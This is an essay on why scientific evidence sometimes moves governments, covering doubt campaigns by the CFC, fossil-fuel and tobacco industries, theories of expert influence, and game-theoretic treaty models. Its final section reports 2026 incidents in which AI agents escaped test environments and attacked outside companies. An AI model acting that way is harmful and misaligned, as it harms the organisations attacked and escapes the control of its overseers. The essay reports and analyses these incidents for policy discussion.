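Many companies had run similar campaigns before the Indian pesticide makers fought the listing of chlorpyrifos. CFC makers disputed the ozone research from 1974, and from 1989 coal, oil, electricity and car companies ran a much larger campaign against limits on greenhouse gases. Scientists have since established beyond reasonable doubt that people are warming the climate, yet no treaty sets binding limits on most countries' emissions. The campaigns are part of the reason, but the cost of giving up fossil fuels is probably a bigger part.

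### How companies contest a finding

A company can argue that nobody should act until there is proof. In 1974 a DuPont vice-president, Raymond McCarthy, told Congress that the new theory of ozone loss was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large companies. He had a point, since nobody had measured any loss. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so waiting until damage was measured meant accepting much more of it.

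An industry can also pay for research that supports its side. The Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby of companies and trade associations, sponsored a report by the forecasting firm AccuWeather just before climate talks in April 1995. The report denied that severe weather had increased. Brulle (2022) notes in *Advocating inaction*, a history of the coalition, that the US National Climatic Data Center had reached the opposite conclusion.

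In 2000 scientists did not know exactly how fast the climate would warm. Lee Raymond, the head of ExxonMobil, exaggerated that uncertainty when he wrote that year that the climate was still too poorly understood for anyone to forecast it reasonably or to justify "drastic measures". *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, reports that the company's own scientists had been forecasting warming since 1977. Their forecasts averaged 0.20°C a decade, with a typical uncertainty of about a fifth, which gives a range of roughly 0.16 to 0.24°C, well above zero.

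Some campaigns target individual scientists. In December 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reported "a discernible human influence on global climate". Ben Santer was the lead author of the chapter behind that conclusion. The coalition and its allies accused him of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons and evading peer review. The IPCC's chairman publicly explained what Santer had done, and governments endorsed the report the following July.

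Finally, companies forecast ruinous costs. In 1998 a trade newspaper cited a coalition-sponsored study that put the cost of the Kyoto climate treaty at up to $120 billion. The White House estimated $7 billion to $12 billion.

The coalition told Congress that the science was uncertain, that cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries had to make cuts too. Each argument affects a different term in the rule that a state gains from a treaty when pL is greater than C. Doubt about the science lowers a government's estimate of L, the loss a treaty would avoid. Cost studies raise its estimate of C, the cost, and pointing to countries without obligations lowers its estimate of p, the chance that others will do their part. A government could accept all the science and still find the other two arguments persuasive.

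### DuPont's promise, 1974–1985

DuPont, which made more than half of America's CFCs, said in a newspaper advertisement in June 1975 that it was "prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed that some of these chemicals endangered health by depleting ozone. A Greenpeace paper, *Du Pont*, reports that the next month a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish". The company did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, so it could still repeat the pledge in March 1988, less than three weeks before it decided to stop production.

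In the 1970s DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science. It and other chemical companies spent $3 million to $5 million on research by university scientists. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997) also quotes DuPont's warning that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. These figures give the size of the industries, not what they would lose by switching to other chemicals.

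CFC producers lost the argument over spray cans. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in them, and others followed before the federal ban of 1978. Smith (1998), in a study of DuPont's ethics, reports that the company lost a third of its CFC business.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to extend the controls to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together producers and companies that used the chemicals. The Alliance urged that any further controls be international. The agency did not carry out its plan, but the Alliance had little to do with that. Forecasts of ozone loss were falling, the press had lost interest, and the Reagan administration disliked regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that an industry lobby was no longer needed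 to discourage new rules.

DuPont's decision to stop funding research on CFC substitutes may have mattered more than its lobbying. The company had been spending $3 million to $4 million a year on this research and stopped in the early 1980s. A producer that stops looking for substitutes keeps the cost of a future ban high, whatever its reasons for stopping.

### The Global Climate Coalition, 1989–2002

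The National Association of Manufacturers started the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after the NASA scientist James Hansen alarmed Congress with his testimony on warming. The Montreal Protocol had just shown that a treaty could force a whole industry to change. The coalition grew from 16 members to 79 in two years. On average, nearly half its members were electricity, coal, steel and rail companies or their associations. Its spending was modest, never much more than $2 million in any year with surviving records.

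At first the coalition got what it wanted. Governments agreed on the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 without binding cuts, which the United States had refused to accept, and the coalition then urged the Senate to approve it. In April 1995, governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate binding limits, despite heavy lobbying. That December, the month of the IPCC report, the coalition's scientists told it in a memorandum that nearly all the arguments of the climate sceptics were false, but it continued to claim that the science was too uncertain to justify mandatory cuts. BP left the coalition in October 1996, and most of the big oil and car companies later followed.

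In July 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators could support both conditions without doubting the science. The coalition had helped to round up support and was meeting members of Congress every week, but its lobbying is unlikely to explain a unanimous vote from both parties, especially as it was losing the public argument about the science. Many senators had coal mines, car factories or oil wells in their states, and the Senate would probably have opposed such a treaty without any coalition.

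The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, required developed countries to cut emissions to an average of 5 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. It required nothing comparable of China or India. President Clinton's government signed it but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected it as not in the country's "economic best interest", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*. White House notes for a meeting with the coalition that June read: "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Notes written at the time are better evidence of influence than a lobbyist's later boast, though officials do flatter their allies. The coalition disbanded in January 2002.

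### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Supran and colleagues collected every known forecast of warming that scientists at Exxon, later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five scientific papers, and compared them with the temperatures that followed. One of their measures was a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of a forecast of no warming)

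A forecast's skill score is the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of a forecast of no warming. If the climate warms by 0.20°C a decade and a scientist predicted 0.25°C, the error is 0.05°C. A forecast of no warming would be wrong by 0.20°C, so the scientist's score is 75 per cent. Forecasts from the company's own models scored 72 per cent on average, and the three forecasts that Hansen gave Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

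Two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check their results against the published documents. A harder problem is that an Exxon manager who read a forecast in 1982 could not know it would prove accurate. Some of the work also appeared in journals, so the company did not keep all of it secret. Still, the study establishes that ExxonMobil knew about as much as government scientists did. The company's scientists had also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, the year Raymond told the public that science could not confirm it.

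### Stronger evidence, weak limits

The IPCC's reports became steadily more confident, but the treaties did not become correspondingly stricter.

| IPCC report | Are people warming the climate? | Next main step on limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming so far could be natural | 1992 convention, with no binding limits |
| 1995 | "Discernible human influence" | Kyoto Protocol, 1997: average 5% cut, developed countries only |
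| 2001 | Likely the main cause of recent warming (at least 66%) | Kyoto takes effect in 2005 without the United States |
| 2007 | Very likely (over 90%) | Copenhagen, 2009: voluntary pledges |
| 2013 | Extremely likely (at least 95%) | Paris Agreement, 2015: countries set their own targets |
| 2021 | Unequivocal | No binding worldwide limits by 2026 |

Under the Paris Agreement, a country must set a target and report on it, but has no legal duty to meet it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 75 per cent between 1990 and 2024.

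The American position has changed with the party in the White House, while the evidence has only grown stronger. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump left again, effective 27 January 2026. Trump calls global warming the "greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". Gelles and Friedman (2026) reported in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that he sent no delegation to the November 2026 climate summit in Turkey, the second in a row he has skipped. Eighteen members of the House of Representatives went anyway to press for cooperation. The United States is also due to leave the 1992 climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

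### Campaigns or costs?

In the 1990s IPCC scientists estimated that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by more than 60 per cent just to stabilise the climate. CFCs had been a minor product even for DuPont, whereas almost every business and household burned fossil fuels. Most of the benefit of one country's cuts also goes to other countries. Suppose that ending all emissions would save the world $1,000 billion in damage, and that one country produces a tenth of the emissions and would suffer a tenth of the damage. If damage is proportional to emissions, that country would save the world $100 billion by ending its own emissions, but only $10 billion of the benefit would be its own.

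| | Cost to the country | Damage it avoids at home |
|---|---|---|
| It ends its own emissions alone | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| Every country ends its emissions | $20 billion | $100 billion |

The United States expected to gain many times its costs from cutting CFCs, even if no other country complied. On climate, it loses by acting alone and gains a lot if everyone acts. This is why the exemption for developing countries was such an effective argument against Kyoto, and it would have been effective without any advertising.

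In *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, Grundmann (2002) points out that by the November 2000 talks, Europe and the United States largely agreed on the science and were arguing about the cheapest way to cut emissions. Americans emitted almost five times the world average per person. Britain and Germany had cut their emissions, but largely by luck, because Britain had closed coal mines and East German industry had collapsed. Grundmann puts more weight on public attention. Around the time of four climate conferences between 1995 and 2001, one leading German newspaper ran 158 reports and *The New York Times* ran 83. But newspapers may simply cover what their governments already care about.

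Cost is only part of the explanation. The European Union had the same evidence and has made its targets legally binding, and in December 2025 its negotiators agreed to cut emissions by 90 per cent from 1990 levels by 2040. It imports most of its oil and gas, so it has fewer producers to protect, but its households and factories still have to pay for the change.

The effects of the campaigns and the costs are also hard to separate, because the campaigns exaggerated the costs. The campaigns probably delayed American limits and made it respectable for politicians to reject the science. But they can't account for weak limits worldwide, since China and India also refused binding cuts, for reasons that had little to do with American lobbyists. Strong evidence was not enough to overcome costs this large.

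### Tobacco and plastics

A long campaign does not always prevent a treaty. British and American researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, and cigarette companies disputed the link for decades. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." In May 2003 the members of the World Health Organization adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. It requires governments to put health warnings on packets, to ban advertising where their constitutions allow, and to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. More than 180 parties have joined, though the United States has signed without ratifying.

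Lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release internal papers that destroyed their credibility. Governments also gave up relatively little by joining the tobacco treaty. A country that reduces smoking protects its own people whatever its neighbours do, and cigarette taxes bring in money.

The plastics talks look more like the climate talks. Governments began work on a treaty in 2022 and gave themselves two years to finish. Rounds in Busan and Geneva ended without agreement, mainly because of a dispute over limiting production (Jendrischik 2026, *Plastikabkommen*). The next round is in Nairobi in March 2027, and the chair thinks a deal is possible then. In early December 2026 he issued a revised text under which the treaty "does not apply to hydrocarbons", the oil and gas compounds that most plastic is made from. Ocean Conservancy objects in *A Gut Punch* that this gives up on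 reducing plastic. Few governments deny that plastic waste is a problem, but better waste collection would cost oil producers little, while a cap on production would reduce their sales.

### When is doubt legitimate?

Companies are sometimes right to contest a finding. In 1974 the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was a calculation not yet backed by measurements, and by the early 1980s scientists were forecasting much less ozone loss. Smith writes that DuPont at first "appeared to have been proved right". Bernhard Ulrich's forecast about West German forests failed, and a power company would have done nothing wrong by questioning it. Companies also often know their products better than anyone else, as AI developers do now. Outside scientists reviewed the ozone research that the CFC makers paid for.

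A company deceives the public when it says things it has good reason to think are false. Managers may honestly disagree with their own scientists, but they can then publish both views and explain why. The Global Climate Coalition received its scientists' memorandum and kept repeating the arguments the scientists had rejected. DuPont's conduct in the 1970s is harder to judge. Its chairman was far more dismissive of the theory that CFCs deplete ozone than the evidence justified, but no known document shows that he believed the theory was true.

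A company can also mislead people without saying anything false, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it compared fallout readings with the wrong safety limit. Paul Bernstein, an economist who wrote several of the coalition's cost studies, later said that they had deliberately not fully examined the cost of doing nothing about climate change.

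## Experts or national interests: how scholars explain the cases

Political scientists have proposed several explanations for why evidence moves governments in some cases and not others. Governments signed a treaty on ozone before anyone had shown what caused the Antarctic hole, but they gave up on binding worldwide limits on emissions after scientists had largely settled what was warming the climate. In *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996) sort theories of international cooperation into three schools, which stress the interests of states, the power of the strongest states, or what governments know and believe. The dispute over environmental treaties has mostly been between the interests and knowledge schools.

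### The four marks of an epistemic community

The best-known theory about knowledge comes from the American political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members can come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists, but they must share four things. The people who pressed for limits on CFCs are his best example:

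- They share values that give them a reason to act. The ozone group thought it wrong to wait for proof when the damage might be irreversible.
- They share beliefs about cause and effect, in this case that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone.
- They agree on how to test a claim, for instance by comparing models with measurements of the air.
- They have a common policy project, which here meant getting governments to restrict CFCs.

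Haas uses the first two marks to separate epistemic communities from other groups that try to influence policy.

| | Shared beliefs about causes | No shared beliefs about causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared values** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared values** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators and government agencies |

Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, while Keynesians may be an epistemic community. Haas also expects members of such a community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine their beliefs about causes, which an interest group would not do.

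In his account, experts matter most when politicians face questions that political experience does little to answer, such as how a gas behaves 20 kilometres up or what will follow from banning it. That experience is more useful for judging what a rival government intends. Even when officials lack technical knowledge, it often takes a crisis or shock to make them look for advice. Experts also need posts in ministries, regulatory agencies or international secretariats, because otherwise their influence fades once the shock has passed.

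The content of the advice matters too. Haas mentions talks on stabilizing commodity prices, which collapsed after experts agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains. He accepts that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve, and that politicians sometimes consult them only to justify waiting or a decision they have already made.

### Experts and the ozone treaty

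Haas interviewed more than 35 people in the United States, Britain, France and Kenya for *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*. He concluded that the epistemic community affected the timing and strictness of the controls. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, because this changed the situation for every other government and company.

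Haas himself recommends testing such a claim by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. The claim holds up fairly well in the ozone case. Members of the expert community held posts at NASA and in the State Department, and the United States led the talks. The European Community, which relied on chemical companies for much of its information, resisted. Joseph Farman, whose team discovered the ozone hole, was British, yet Britain remained one of the strongest opponents of cuts until 1988. That also fits the theory, since Farman measured ozone for a research institute and had no role in British policy.

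However, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a UCLouvain chart based on Haas's work, includes not only Molina, Rowland and other scientists but also Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and John Negroponte, the assistant secretary of state above him. If officials count as members once they agree with the scientists, it is partly true by definition that the community influenced American policy. A better test is whether the community persuaded outsiders who had reasons to resist. The strongest evidence that it did is DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs, nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported.

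DuPont's role also supports a different explanation. In *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, Falkner (2005) writes that leading chemical firms, including DuPont and its British competitor ICI, did much to shape governments' negotiating positions. The two accounts are compatible to the extent that scientists persuaded the companies. They conflict where a company changed its position for commercial reasons, as DuPont partly did in 1986, when it feared that Congress would restrict only American producers.

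### An easier case and a harder one

Haas included his article on ozone in a 1992 collection he edited, alongside case studies by other authors. Arms control was a promising subject for the theory because nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders had no experience to draw on and relied on abstract arguments about how such a war might start. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that American experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control, that it spread to the Soviet Union, and that the two governments wrote it into the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

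The evidence for this is much stronger on the American side than on the Soviet side, where it shows only that physicists persuaded other physicists. Adler also found that the American experts were several factions allied against common rivals. This finding fits poorly with *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013), which proposes that more cohesive communities have more influence. The arms controllers may have needed to agree only on the treaty, not on all their reasons for supporting it.

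Whaling was a much harder case. M. J. Peterson's study distinguished whale biologists from industry managers and from environmentalists. The biologists had official standing in the International Whaling Commission from the start, but the whaling industry's governments overruled them in the 1950s and 1960s, and environmentalists overtook them in influence in the 1970s. In *Epistemic Communities*, a reply to one of Haas's critics, Dunlop suggests that the biologists may have responded to this "political eclipse" by joining the environmentalists in a winning coalition. Some individuals may have done so, but the Scientific Committee as a body did not, since it opposed a blanket moratorium and later clashed with opponents of whaling over safe quotas.

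A defender of Haas could reply that the biologists failed because they lacked some of the four marks of an epistemic community. The committee's members disagreed widely about how many fin whales the fleets could safely catch, so they hardly had a consensus. But this reply makes the theory difficult to refute, because any experts who fail can be said not to have been an epistemic community. Researchers can avoid the problem only by identifying the community before they look at the outcome, and few have tried. In a later handbook chapter, *Epistemic Communities*, Dunlop (2011) found 638 works that cited Haas's introduction, but very few that identified a community by its four marks. Most used the term loosely for any group of experts who advise a government.

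Governments can also choose between rival groups of experts. Dunlop's own research was on growth hormones for cattle. American and European experts interpreted the same evidence differently, and each side's government then used its own experts to justify its policy. The physicists who fitted different formulas to the same underground explosions in 1959 helped Washington and Moscow justify their policies in much the same way.

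### Pushers, draggers, bystanders and intermediates

In 1994 Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta sorted countries into four types by their vulnerability and abatement cost, and used these types to predict each government's position. Their explanation does not depend on experts persuading governments.

| | Low abatement cost | High abatement cost |
|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher, which demands strict rules | Intermediate, which is torn |
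| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander, which has little at stake | Dragger, which resists |

They compared these predictions with the positions countries took on the 1987 Montreal Protocol and the 1985 Helsinki sulphur protocol. For ozone, they used skin cancer to measure vulnerability, though they knew that the disease has other causes and that ultraviolet light does other damage.

The theory fits much of the acid rain dispute well. Norway and the Soviet Union had a lot to gain and little to pay, and both supported cuts. Britain, which burned coal and sent much of its sulphur abroad, refused to sign the Helsinki protocol, as the theory predicts for a dragger. Poland counts as an intermediate because its forests were dying but its economy ran on high-sulphur coal. It did not sign either, but this is only weak support for the theory, which would also have allowed an intermediate to sign.

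Ozone is a harder test. The United States and the European Community both had large CFC industries and many light-skinned people, but the United States pushed for controls and the Community resisted them. Europe even seems to have had lower abatement costs, because it still used CFCs in many spray cans, where they were cheapest to replace, while Americans had already given up most of that use. Europe's resistance makes more sense as a defence of its producers. National averages don't show that a few companies would bear much of the cost, while the benefit would be spread over millions of people who did not know they were at risk.

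A treaty can also change the cost of complying with it. DuPont stopped looking for CFC substitutes when the pressure for regulation faded, so that cost depended partly on what companies expected governments to do.

### Who tells a state that it is vulnerable?

One objection to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta is that a government can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. People in northern Quebec couldn't see the ozone layer or taste the PCBs in seal fat. Haas accepts that states pursue their interests, but argues that under uncertainty they may not know what those interests are until experts tell them.

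West Germany reversed its position on acid rain when its people's beliefs about their forests changed, although the forests were receiving about as much acid as before. Much of the damage they feared never happened, so a researcher who measured the country's vulnerability by the damage scientists later confirmed would fail to predict the reversal. Using what West Germans feared at the time would predict it, but the researcher would then have to explain the fear, which came from scientists through the press.

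National interests affect which findings scientists produce and how governments interpret them, so the work does not divide neatly into scientists informing governments of the danger and governments weighing the costs. Britain stopped paying for Antarctic ozone research in 1985 while it was opposing strong controls. The nuclear powers insisted that governments should choose the members of the UN radiation committee. Grundmann notes that governments also nominate scientists to the IPCC and negotiate the wording of its summaries. Karen Litfin, who studied the ozone talks, complained that Haas's approach neglects how often scientific information simply gives each side better arguments for what it already wanted.

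Governments and companies have limited influence over what their scientists report. Weapons scientists at Livermore reported that a nuclear war could cause severe cooling, and Exxon's scientists forecast global warming accurately. Haas points out that the chemical industry's atmospheric scientists stood by their findings even when these went against their employer's immediate interests. Governments and companies evidently found it easier to withhold money from research, or to play down its results, than to get scientists to report the opposite of what they had found.

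### Knowing the extent, the causes or the consequences

Some kinds of knowledge may move governments more than others. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov distinguishes between knowledge of a problem's extent, its causes and its consequences. In *Science and international environmental policy*, Dimitrov (2006) compares ozone and air pollution, on which governments made treaties, with forests and coral reefs, on which they made no comparable ones. He argues that knowledge of cross-border consequences matters most, because a government needs it to work out what it would gain if other countries changed their behaviour.

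Deforestation is his most useful case. Scientists knew a good deal about how much forest was disappearing and why, but they had much less reliable evidence about how forest loss in one country affected people in another. A government could therefore accept all the figures on forest loss and still regard deforestation as some other country's problem.

Knowledge of cross-border harm explains the Montreal Protocol better than scientific consensus in general does. In 1987 scientists had not shown what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but they knew that a thinner ozone layer would expose people in every country to more ultraviolet light, whoever had released the CFCs. For acid rain, the "blame matrices" provided similar evidence by estimating how much of the sulphur falling on each country came from abroad.

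Knowledge of shared consequences is a weaker explanation for what happened next. In 1988, proof that CFCs were destroying ozone helped persuade DuPont and several governments that a 50 per cent cut was not enough. The whaling moratorium is another exception, since most of the countries that voted for it would have suffered no material harm from whaling. Climate change has well-documented consequences that cross every border, yet there are no binding worldwide limits on emissions. Knowing that the consequences are shared may give governments a reason to negotiate, but it does not make the cuts affordable.

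### Advocates and public attention

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann objects to explaining the ozone treaty by scientific consensus alone. He argues that, strictly speaking, there was no epistemic community at first, only a few outspoken scientists. Many of their colleagues considered Rowland an extremist for demanding a ban on CFC sprays in the 1970s. A consensus came later and took deliberate work. In the early 1980s six bodies published differing assessments of the ozone layer, which gave opponents of regulation contradictions to quote. Robert Watson of NASA then brought the scientists together to write a single report, published in 1986. Grundmann accepts that governments used such reports to justify controls, but doubts that the reports drove the decision.

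He gives more credit to a network of scientists, campaigners and officials who worked to influence public opinion across borders. The American delegation courted journalists to raise expectations that reluctant governments would find hard to disappoint. In early 1987 American environmentalists campaigned in Britain so effectively that the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

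Grundmann thinks the founders of the IPCC learned the wrong lesson from ozone. They made consensus the priority, and scientists who had spoken out about the climate in the 1980s mostly fell silent. In 1999, after a draft report leaked, the leaders of one IPCC working group told their authors to answer journalists with "no comment". Industry-funded sceptics followed no such rule and dominated the public argument in America. Grundmann calls his conclusion speculative, and it is hard to test because a more combative IPCC might also have lost the trust of governments.

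Some of the evidence also weighs against public attention as an explanation for the treaty. By Grundmann's count, *The New York Times* ran eight articles on ozone depletion in the weeks before the Montreal Protocol, against two in the German press, yet West Germany was already seeking to eliminate CFCs by 2000. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that ozone depletion ranked only fourteenth in an American poll taken in the winter of 1987–88, while the government was considering the treaty. Grundmann would answer that politicians pay more attention to newspapers than to polls. Even so, public pressure seems to have mattered more for spray cans in the 1970s, when consumers stopped buying them, than for the treaty.

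### How stronger evidence can shrink a treaty

The discussion so far has treated each government as weighing its own position. But a government's best choice also depends on what the others do, and economists have reached a surprising result about this.

Suppose ten identical countries can each cut their pollution at a cost of 4.5. Every country that cuts gives all ten countries, itself included, a benefit of b. Stronger evidence of harm raises b, because each cut now appears to prevent more damage. If k countries join a treaty and cut, each member's net gain is

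net gain = k × b − 4.5

When b is 1, four members would each get a benefit of 4 at a cost of 4.5, so a treaty needs at least five. With exactly five, each member gains 0.5. If one leaves, the other four would lose by cutting, so they stop, and the leaver loses its 0.5 too. All five therefore have a reason to stay. A sixth country has no reason to join, because it would gain 1.5 (6 − 4.5) as a member but gets 5 at no cost by staying out.

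When b rises to 2, three members are enough, since 3 × 2 = 6 is more than 4.5. For the same reason as before, a treaty of three is stable and a larger one is not. Once b exceeds 4.5, each country gains from cutting regardless of what the others do, so it needs no treaty.

| Benefit from each country's cut (b) | Countries that cut | Total net gain | Total net gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
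| 1 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 2 | 3 | 46.5 | 155 |
| 3 | 2 | 51 | 255 |
| 5 | 10 | 455 | 455 |

The world is better off with three countries cutting at b = 2 than with five at b = 1, but it gets only 30 per cent of what full cooperation would bring, down from 50 per cent. Fewer countries are needed to make a treaty worthwhile at b = 2, so more can leave the cutting to others.

None of the treaties in this history visibly shrank as the evidence improved, and the ozone treaty grew until it included everyone. The model leaves out two important features of that case. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even on its own, which puts it in the bottom row. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Suppose the ten countries impose a penalty of t on any country that leaves. A member of a full treaty now gets 10b − 4.5 if it stays and 9b − t if it leaves,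 so it stays whenever

t > 4.5 − b

The necessary penalty falls from 3.5 when b is 1 to 2.5 when b is 2, so once a treaty punishes outsiders, stronger evidence makes it easier to hold together. But the other members must be willing to impose the penalty. The Montreal Protocol's parties could do this fairly cheaply because CFCs were a small part of world trade. Cutting off trade with a country that refused to limit carbon dioxide would cost its trading partners far more.

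### What a known threshold changes

In the model, each cut brings the same benefit. But some damage comes suddenly, when pollution crosses a threshold, and this can change a government's calculation. Suppose ten players must together contribute 150 to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 20. If nine have given 15 each, the last player has good reason to pay the remaining 15 to avoid losing 20.

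If the players know only that the threshold is between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, the last player's contribution of 15 reduces the chance of disaster by 15 percentage points. That reduction is worth only 0.15 × 20 = 3 to the player, so contributing no longer makes sense for that player or anyone else in the same position.

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning in a laboratory experiment with groups of ten people playing for real money. Some groups knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, while others were uncertain about one or both. Players could make nonbinding pledges before deciding how much to give. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss, even when they did not know its exact size, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

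The result suggests that research on where a threshold lies could help negotiators more than further research on how bad it would be to cross it. After 1988, ozone negotiators had something close to a known target, the chlorine level at which scientists expected the Antarctic hole to close, whereas Carl Sagan could give only a very rough estimate of how many burning cities would cause a nuclear winter. But the experiment involved ten equal players with no voters or industries to answer to, which is much simpler than a negotiation among nearly two hundred unequal states.

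## What AI evidence has moved governments to do, 2023–2026

Between 2023 and the end of 2026, the evidence that frontier AI is dangerous shifted from expert predictions to incidents in which AI systems left their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Governments responded with summits, a scientific panel, a channel for reporting incidents and a European inquiry. By early December 2026, no government had accepted an international limit on how capable AI systems may become, and most of what they did agree to required little of them.

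### Warnings without measurements, 2023–2025

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It expressed expert judgement and contained no new findings. About a week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park that November. The timing suggests that the experts' alarm influenced him, though he also wanted Britain to attract the AI industry. At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

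The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, in which about 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio assess the research. The first full edition, in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early must rely on weak evidence, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. Two weeks later, the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump had already revoked President Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The evidence had not weakened, so the change of president explains the American reversal better than the science does.

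Work on Europe's binding AI rules began before the warnings of 2023. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in 2021. Negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, which deals mainly with human rights and democracy, began in 2022. The warnings may have influenced the AI Act's provisions for the most capable models, which legislators were still working out in 2023.

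### The UN panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026. The United Nations panel has 40 members, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. They warned chiefly that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious use.

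The panel also saw the evidence dilemma as a crucial problem for policymakers, and the speed of progress makes it worse. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite the panel's estimate that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. If the trend continues, that capacity will by then have grown by a factor of between

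2^(10/7) ≈ 2.7 and 2^(10/4) ≈ 5.7

A government that waits for the next report will have better evidence, but much of it will be about systems older and weaker than the ones the government has to deal with.

Even a yearly report is fast compared with the assessments of the IPCC, the climate panel, which take six or seven years each. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that those countries wanted governments to have more say in choosing the AI panel's experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke also questions whether the AI panel can stay independent of industry, since four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies.

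The report came out five days before all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it did not cause the meeting, which the General Assembly had already arranged. The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. Tanner and colleagues summarize a private discussion later that month in which several participants credited the panel with extending the UN's attention beyond "capacity-building", meaning help for countries to develop and use AI, to safety and security. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, however, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

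### The companies' disclosures

The most striking evidence came from the companies that build the systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists their disclosures. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find and exploit serious security flaws in widely used software. On 4 June it said that its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and it called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

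Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI connected the activity with its own tests, so for a time OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. OpenAI then paused some of its model training, which is more than any government had asked of it.

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories were most worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Anthropic's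 chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the statement was partly the work of management.

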